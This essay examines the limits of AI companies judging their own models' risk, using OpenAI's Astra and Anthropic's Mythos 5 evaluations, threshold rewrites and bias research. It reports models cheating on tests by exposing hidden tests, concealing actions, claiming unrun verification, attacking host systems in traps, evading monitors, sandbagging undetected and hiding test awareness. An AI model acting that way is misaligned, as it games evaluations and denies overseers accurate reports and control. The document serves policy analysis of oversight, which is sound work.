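# Limits of corporate self-regulation of AI risk when profit and safety estimates conflict

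## How AI companies decide whether a model is safe enough

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, and some of these can do serious harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. So before a company releases a model, it estimates how dangerous the model is and decides whether its protections are good enough. For the most part, nobody outside the company has to agree with that decision, and the company earns more money, and earns it sooner, if it decides the protections are sufficient.

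AI companies regulate themselves when they decide whether their own models are safe enough. In self-regulation, a company or an industry sets its own safety rules, judges its own compliance and applies its own sanctions. People disagree about whether this can slow a company down when slowing down is expensive. Critics argue that it cannot, even if the company has honest staff and strong corporate governance. That claim is stronger than the familiar complaint about greed, and harder to establish.

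### One model from testing to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra is a good example because it was the first model OpenAI placed at the highest danger level in its own rules, so the company had to go through every step.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, it defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly expand existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the "Critical" threshold would create unprecedented ways of causing it. Severe harm means thousands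 of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The thresholds are based on accounts of how harm could occur, which an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, approves. OpenAI credits Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks for parts of the design.

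On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the results of further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI did not fully trust that score because material from the test might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version using 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.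 In the browser, it assembled an attack that broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

OpenAI's own employees did much of this work, including designing the replacement test. In its account, the company did not name the experts or say who paid them. Anthropic works in a similar way. It reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, with additional testing by outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

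Next, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own employees compare the results with the threshold. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can count as Critical in cybersecurity if it finds and exploits unknown flaws, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert-led results that OpenAI described concerned one browser and one operating system, and it is unclear whether that counts as "many". OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, which obliged the company to do more work before release, so in this case the judgement favoured caution. Anthropic faces the same difficulty with the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model has passed that threshold, and it treats Opus 5 as though it had.

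Choosing safeguards was the longest and most awkward step in Astra's case. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it had not specified any when it published the framework. In August 2026, the company was still rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI was therefore still working out at least part of the standard Astra had to meet during the delay.

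The protections themselves came in layers:

- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. On a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor.
- Automatic filters look for misuse, and accounts that seem risky face tighter limits.
- Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions at first.
- A further system reads the model's written reasoning and stops actions that look unauthorised.

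OpenAI also set traps to see whether the model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, with production safeguards off, and Astra attempted none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported less reassuring findings. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI reasonably pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But the standard in OpenAI's framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and someone still has to decide whether a 91.5%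 refusal rate and a partly evadable monitor are sufficient.

A developer can also vary safeguards by customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two versions. The version for general use has extra blocks on risky work in biology and cybersecurity.

At OpenAI, sign-off begins with the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, and "OpenAI Leadership" then makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is worded more loosely, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. OpenAI published two posts about Astra's safety in the days around its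 release, but neither names the person or body that approved it.

Anthropic is more explicit about who decides. Under its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public purpose, learn of the decision afterwards. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, however, the board and the trust must both approve. The trust may also ask for an outside review. Otherwise, such a review is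 compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, calls the capability condition "a very high bar".

So up to the level of the board, the people who draft, review and approve all work for the company whose product is waiting.

The last step is deployment, which often happens in two stages. In internal deployment a company's own staff use the model for their work, and in external deployment customers use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. When a model is released externally, its developer writes and publishes a system card, a report of the model's test results and the developer's risk judgements. The developer can revise the card later. For example,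 the OpenAI (2026) card for Astra has changelog entries from 22 and 29 September, one for updated alignment tests and one for a new product built on the model.

System cards do more than advertise a model. In its card for Opus 5, which runs to more than 190 pages, Anthropic disclosed that the model had occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. Readers can learn a good deal from the card, but they cannot check the figure or find out what the company left out.

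### Three kinds of self-regulation

Self-regulation covers arrangements that differ greatly in strength. A single firm may write rules for itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. An industry body may write and enforce rules for its members, as the Direct Selling Association does for American companies that sell door to door or through personal contacts. A private body may also do this under government supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because those brokers answer to a body they do not control, backed by a public authority, a good record for that system would tell us little about a company that supervises itself.

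Frontier AI developers mostly regulate themselves individually rather than as an industry. They have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI takes the forum's feedback into account where it sees fit, but the company itself makes the release decision.

An AI company can write its own safety rules, judge whether it has followed them and be responsible for enforcing them, as Anthropic's experience shows. In October 2024, the company published a review of its first year under its policy, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track the gaps in its testing and lengthened the interval between tests to six months, reasoning that rushing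 made the tests worse. These decisions may have been sensible, and nobody forced the company to publish them, but it was judging its own compliance and relaxing a deadline it had missed.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Revisions can weaken the policy or strengthen it. One of the 2026 versions strengthened it by giving the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for an outside review.

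As of late 2026, Anthropic describes its safety policy as voluntary, but California and the European Union legally require some of the risk assessment and disclosure, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for those requirements. The developer still chooses its thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed one, judges the safeguards and picks the release date. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) contrast this with older industries, where an aircraft maker does not decide alone whether a plane may fly and a drug company does not make the final judgment on its own trials. Their opinion piece supports a bill that would license outside verifiers, but the contrast is fair as a description.

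### The argument against relying on it

The objection to this arrangement runs as follows:

1. Release rests on the developer's own estimate of the risk, and that estimate leaves wide room for judgement.
2. The people who make the estimate gain from a low figure, and this biases even honest people.
3. The firm bears only part of the loss that a bad release could cause.
4. Competition punishes the firm that waits.
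5. Internal governance, meaning boards, trusts and safety committees, cannot reliably withstand these pressures.

Therefore nobody can rely on self-regulation to slow deployment when slowing is costly.

The conclusion is that the public cannot count on a company to delay a release, even though companies will sometimes do so when waiting loses them money. This is easier to defend than a prediction that companies will always release, but it is also harder to test, because a single pause does not refute it.

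Not all of these pressures have to be present for a company to release a model too early. It may do so despite an accurate risk estimate if outsiders would bear most of the loss, and even a company that would bear the whole loss may misjudge the risk because its staff want to ship. But the argument does depend on the claim that boards and trusts don't reliably resist these pressures. If they did, the pressures would still exist but would not determine when models are released.

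There are strong arguments for letting developers judge the safety of their own models. Developers know their systems best, and Freedman and Hadfield themselves grant that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, although they would like more of it outside. An outside judge who knows less could easily do worse, both by blocking harmless models and by approving dangerous ones. Developers also have reason to be careful, because a company whose model caused a disaster could expect to damage its reputation, lose customers and face much harsher laws.

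Companies have held back in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company temporarily slowed its work to meet its own standards. By November, OpenAI was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic, though itself an AI developer, writes that the best way to implement its safety recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. A company can believe this and still think its own restraint has some value in the meantime. How much value depends a good deal on the times companies have paused. A pause is evidence that self-restraint works only to the extent that waiting was expensive and the company was free to go ahead.

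## What a fair risk estimate would be, and how much judgement it leaves

The argument against self-regulation begins with the claim that a developer's risk estimate leaves wide room for judgement. That is not a fault in itself, since doctors and engineers use judgement too. The question is whether the estimate is still fair, and a fair estimate passes three tests:

- It is calibrated. Of all the events to which the estimator gives a 1% chance, about 1% happen.
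- Its errors do not lean towards the estimator's interest. A company will get some models wrong, but it should not underrate danger more often than it overrates it.
- Outsiders can check it. Someone with no stake in the release can see the evidence and follow the reasoning.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are harder to check than weather forecasts, because a forecaster makes hundreds of predictions a year and soon learns whether it rained. If a company gives each of 30 releases a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that estimate is correct, it has about a 74% chance of seeing no catastrophe (0.99³⁰). But if the real chance is 5% each time, it still has a 21% chance of seeing none. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, and it is nearly useless for telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000. New models also tend to be more capable than old ones,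 so the record of old models may not apply to them.

Learning from failures may not be possible either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries gradually became safer by learning from accidents. That doesn't work if the first serious accident is irreversible or global.

Developers also seldom give a number that others can check. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic summarised the risk from misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) as "low". About two weeks later it corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the document. The correction probably only fixed an inconsistency, but readers can't tell how much smaller a "very low" risk is than a "low" one.

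A company could test its calibration on more common events, for example by predicting how many people will get past a filter in a month. Good results would be somewhat reassuring, although a company that predicts small failures well can still predict large ones badly.

Calibration mostly can't be checked, because nobody can compare a catastrophe estimate with the truth and see which way it errs. Judging whether an estimate is fair therefore depends more on the other two tests. In practice, this means asking how many steps in the estimate could reasonably have gone either way, and who made those choices. The more such steps there are, the more a company's interest in release, or even an honest person's preferences, can affect the result.

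### Choices made before and during testing

A developer chooses the wording of its thresholds and can change it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version of the framework in August 2025.

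Smaller edits can matter too. One made Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research harder to reach. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, a model could reach the threshold by helping to double the rate of progress the company would expect without much help from AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, also requires progress to be twice the fastest rate that the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Both versions require the company to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

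Developers also choose which tests count. Anthropic's recent models beat the best human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research ability, so the company stopped relying on those tests. This was sensible, because a test that every new model passes cannot be used to tell dangerous models from safe ones. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied mostly on the experience of its own staff, who had used the model heavily and did not think it was close to replacing senior researchers. It supported this view with examples from 886 everyday uses, including one in which the model claimed to have verified some work "end-to-end" without running it. The company also used an index of overall capability. Mythos 5 was above the long-run trend on this index, but by about as much as the previous leading model. Finally, Anthropic cited unpublished internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research.

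Outside tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. Still, the main evidence had moved from test scores to staff impressions and private figures, which are harder to check. Anthropic had anticipated this in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It began writing extra risk reports so that it wouldn't rely on those assessments alone.

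A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. In one test of Mythos 5, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, models had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. They normally had two hours and one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When Anthropic also tried giving them 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts with their scores, Mythos 5 improved on every measure except one. Anthropic reported both sets of results. But testers who stop early will usually get a more reassuring result, and a developer still has to decide how much effort a real attacker would make.

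The model's own behaviour can make its risk harder to estimate. Anthropic did much of its weapons testing on a version of Mythos 5 without the usual training against harmful requests. Even this version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

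After testing, someone has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's predecessor to Astra. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

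GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model put code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing details of the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

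| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. Each rule has some justification. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Counting the attempt as a success makes sense to anyone worried about what the model could achieve for a criminal, who may not care whether it followed the instructions. Leaving the attempts out avoids the question, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would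 have been most informative. METR also thinks that the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, which the tester chooses.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on its own main measurement.

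METR was not selling the model, and it published all three results. A developer could have published just one without misreporting anything. The lowest would suit a company arguing that its model is below a danger threshold, and the highest would suit a company that wants to advertise its model's capabilities.

### From test results to real use

Even when a score is undisputed, someone still has to use it to predict what will happen when people use the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She expects accuracy to get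 worse as evaluators move from single models to systems of several models acting together.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, it found that the model was aware of being tested at significant rates and did not always express this awareness in its written reasoning.

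These evaluators still think testing has some value. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, said test results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to further a long-term goal.

But people can read the same result in opposite ways. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, which included concealing what it had done, was fairly easy to spot. This reassured METR, because a company that catches these problems would probably catch worse ones. It also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator needs deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model is misbehaving less or hiding it better, and a normal pre-release test does not give that access.

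When evidence is this ambiguous, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI treated its failure to rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra as a reason for extra caution. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and its higher threshold concerns new ones. In a single document, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as over the lower threshold unless compelling evidence showed otherwise, but did not apply the same default to the higher one.

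### Mythos 5 and the threshold for new weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to everyone else. Anthropic wrote in the system card that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could make them much more capable of developing new chemical or biological weapons. But the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for such weapons.

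The threshold's wording was two weeks old. Under the April policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. On 26 May, Anthropic replaced this wording. A model must now be able to stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In notes to the July version, Anthropic explains that this "small number" could be in the hundreds, and that a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19's would count.

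The change therefore seems to have raised the bar for the model's expertise and lowered it for the damage. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5 is close to the April wording on help. The model still might not have crossed the April threshold, which required extreme damage. But the new wording put Mythos 5 further from the threshold on the amount of help a model must give.

Anthropic said on its policy page that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the change, it called the new wording a clarification of what it had always intended and said that its past arguments would still hold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by a service that monitors company policies, reproduces the passage. There is a good case for the new wording, since "significantly help" is vague and a question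 about replacing specialists is more concrete. Still, Anthropic changed the threshold shortly before announcing that a model fell below it, and outsiders cannot tell whether what the company already knew about Mythos 5 influenced the wording.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could let generalists replace top specialists on at least some tasks.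 However, six teams is a small sample, and every team had the model, so the comparison does not show what the specialists could have done alone.

Experts who tested the model on weapons tasks also said it was the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

On the other side, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. The model was good at combining and extending published knowledge, but it rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were really new. It also showed poor strategic judgement. It carried on with plans after detecting flaws in them, and reviewers had to make it revise optimistic designs and timelines. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

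Anthropic added two general reasons for caution about its own high scores. In its experience, AI does worse in real work than in well-specified tests, and people need a lot of scientific and technical skill to get the best out of a model. Both reasons are plausible, but both lower the risk estimate, and neither is based on measurements from this case.

Anthropic called the decision "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the border. It described the resulting risk of catastrophe as low, but significantly uncertain and higher than for any previous model. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

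The decision may not have changed the release much. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the threat. It had already added new blocks on advanced biology to Fable 5. But crossing the threshold also triggers the standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, which requires a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, even if they steal the model. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, and would have struggled to meet it here. It acknowledged in the card that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities.

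Outsiders can verify some of this. Both versions of the threshold are public. Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA test, using sequences nobody had published, and the consulting firm Deloitte ran part of the expert testing. Outside specialists graded several exercises. But Anthropic published only summaries, without the full plans or the conversations behind them. Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing plans for weapons would be reckless. For similar reasons, Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs, so nobody knows whether they would work.

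The most important step was deciding that weak ideas and poor strategy outweighed the rice exercise. A reader of the card can judge whether that sounds reasonable but cannot repeat the comparison using the original material. Either decision would have been defensible on the published evidence.

### How much the frameworks settle in advance

A developer could reduce this freedom by committing in advance to exact thresholds, tests and responses. To examine how far developers have done so, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for discretionary phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. One or two researchers did the first scoring and two others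 reviewed it.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI came second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Developers could therefore do much better using existing practices, but would still fall far short of the full standard.

The best existing practice was weakest in analysing and evaluating risk, the area that matters most here. The median score there was 17%, and a company combining the best practices would reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. None published estimates of the probability or severity of the dangers it had identified. Without these estimates, nobody can tell whether a particular release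 kept the risk within the company's own limits.

These scores are based on what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The researchers also checked whether a framework contained a commitment without judging how good the commitment was. They used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

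Stelling and colleagues also acknowledged that their scoring involved judgement, and other assessors have reached different results. Meta slightly outscored Google DeepMind in their study, while the website AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. But Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores, so anyone who disagrees can point to the exact step they dispute, which developers' risk estimates seldom allow.

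### Whether only the developer can judge

Developers know their own systems best, which is a reason to think that only they can make these judgements well. Their staff have versions of a model without safeguards and may have used it for weeks before anyone else. Outsiders know especially little about models that a company uses only internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this lack of information prevents policymakers from assessing the risk. METR, an outside evaluator, also needed OpenAI's figures to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol.

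This is a strong objection to handing the estimate to an outsider who sees only what the public sees. But whoever knows the most won't necessarily judge fairly. The owner of a house usually knows more about its faults than any surveyor, and buyers still hire surveyors. Better knowledge makes an estimator's errors smaller on average, but the remaining errors can still lean in the estimator's favour. Knowing more may even help someone find good arguments for the answer they want.

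The claim about skill is also weaker than the claim about access. Anthropic relied heavily on outside biologists and testing firms for its judgement on biological weapons. Charnock and colleagues give examples of what outsiders found once developers gave them access. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses. British and American government testers, working with unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse filters, found ways around them, which the companies then used to improve their protections. The companies' own staff had missed these holes, although a hole in a safeguard is easier to verify than an estimate of catastrophic risk.

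A researcher who has worked with a model every day for weeks has a sense of its limits that no document fully conveys. Anthropic's judgement on automated research depended largely on that kind of experience, so an outside reviewer would have to interview the researchers and rely on their honesty. The objection therefore shows that a good estimate needs the developer's evidence and the cooperation of its staff, but not that the developer should also decide what the evidence means.

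## How interest biases honest judgement

A developer's staff know more than anyone about its new model, and they also work for the company that wants to sell it. This gives them a conflict of interest, a position in which someone's gain could sway a judgement that others rely on. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest in a case about that company even if she rules fairly. It is therefore easy to show that AI developers have a conflict of interest, but showing that their risk estimates are too low takes evidence about how people in this position behave.

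### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

A company's financial interest can lower its risk estimate in several ways. The crudest is lying, such as reporting a risk of 1% while believing it is 5%.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. A researcher who hopes to release a model might search for flaws in an alarming test result but accept a reassuring one without checking it, and then report a 1% risk that she sincerely believes is accurate.

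Selection can lower a company's risk estimate even if nobody's reasoning is biased. Suppose ten researchers study a model and honestly put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, up to 10%. Their average is 5.5%. If the three most worried people leave the company, never join it, or aren't invited to the meeting, the average of the remaining seven is 4%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the company's estimate has fallen because of whom it hires, promotes and listens to.

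Motivated reasoning or selection could each be enough to support the argument against self-regulation, if it usually pushes risk estimates down. Lying would make things worse, but a critic doesn't have to accuse anyone of it. The threat of punishment may deter a liar, but it does little to remedy sincere bias, because someone who believes her estimate doesn't think she is doing anything wrong.

### People assigned to a side at random

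Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell motivated reasoning from selection. A lawyer who overrates her client's case may have talked herself into it, or she may have taken the client because she already believed in the case. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by assigning people to sides at random.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on a lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Two people received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both of them money. If they failed to agree, they had to accept the award of a real judge who had read the same material. Before negotiating,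 each person guessed the judge's award, which was $30,560, and could earn a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, which gave them a reason to guess honestly.

In this series of experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. The 1995 experiment also tested the cause by telling some people which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Those who knew their side while reading disagreed more about the award and failed to settle more often. Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the work in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019).

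The hypothesis behind the design, in Autor's words, was that it is "easier to process information in a biased way" than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. If that is right, AI companies' tests of their own models are prone to bias, because staff know before the first test which result would let the company go ahead.

The plaintiffs and defendants had their own money at stake. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined people who were only advising someone else, which is closer to the position of a company's risk assessor. In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four on the sale of a firm called E-Settle. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first gave their clients a public report on the firm's value, then wrote a private estimate that only the experimenter would see. The experimenters told the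 agents to be as impartial as they could and paid them an extra $3 if the private estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

The sellers' agents privately valued the firm at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the experts' value. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below. In another experiment with the same design, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

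Money didn't seem to cause the bias. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some could hope for future business from the client. The agents on a flat fee were biased too, and Moore and colleagues found that private estimates did not differ significantly between the pay schemes. They concluded that being accountable to someone with a clear preference mattered more. So a company might not solve the problem by paying its risk assessors a fixed salary instead of shares. But the experiment had only 56 agents and the sums were a few dollars, so it cannot show that a stake worth millions has no effect.

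These participants were mostly young people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Professionals might do better, although working auditors in another of the experiments showed a smaller bias in the same direction. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

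Listing the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to do this before guessing the award. Without this step, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. People expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune.

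So a good procedure can reduce bias where good intentions don't. Anthropic has a somewhat similar procedure in which colleagues look for weaknesses in its draft Risk Reports. Nobody has published a test of whether this makes the reports less biased, and people are probably less willing to dwell on the faults of something they have spent a year building than on those of a stranger's lawsuit.

The biases in these experiments are also moderate. The sellers' agents gave a figure about 1.8 times that of the buyers' agents, and a bias of that size would not make a company release an obviously catastrophic model. Suppose a company releases any model whose risk it puts below 2%. If it halves every estimate, it makes the wrong decision only about models whose fair estimate lies between 2% and 4%. However, small biases can compound over the many steps of a risk estimate. If a company understates the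 risk by 20% at each of five steps, such as choosing the tests and scoring the results, and these errors multiply, its final estimate is about a third of the fair one (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

There is much more evidence from real work in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that compared industry-funded trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) summarises the results from 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At that second rate, if 50 out of 100 other trials reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 industry-funded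 trials would.

The usual checks on trial quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials did about as well as other trials on most checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. An outsider who checked only whether a company had followed good testing practice would therefore have missed the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several other places where it could have entered, including how a sponsor frames the question, analyses the data and selects results to report. Sismondo adds the choice of dose, patients and length of trial. AI developers make similar choices when they word a threshold or decide how hard to push a model in a test.

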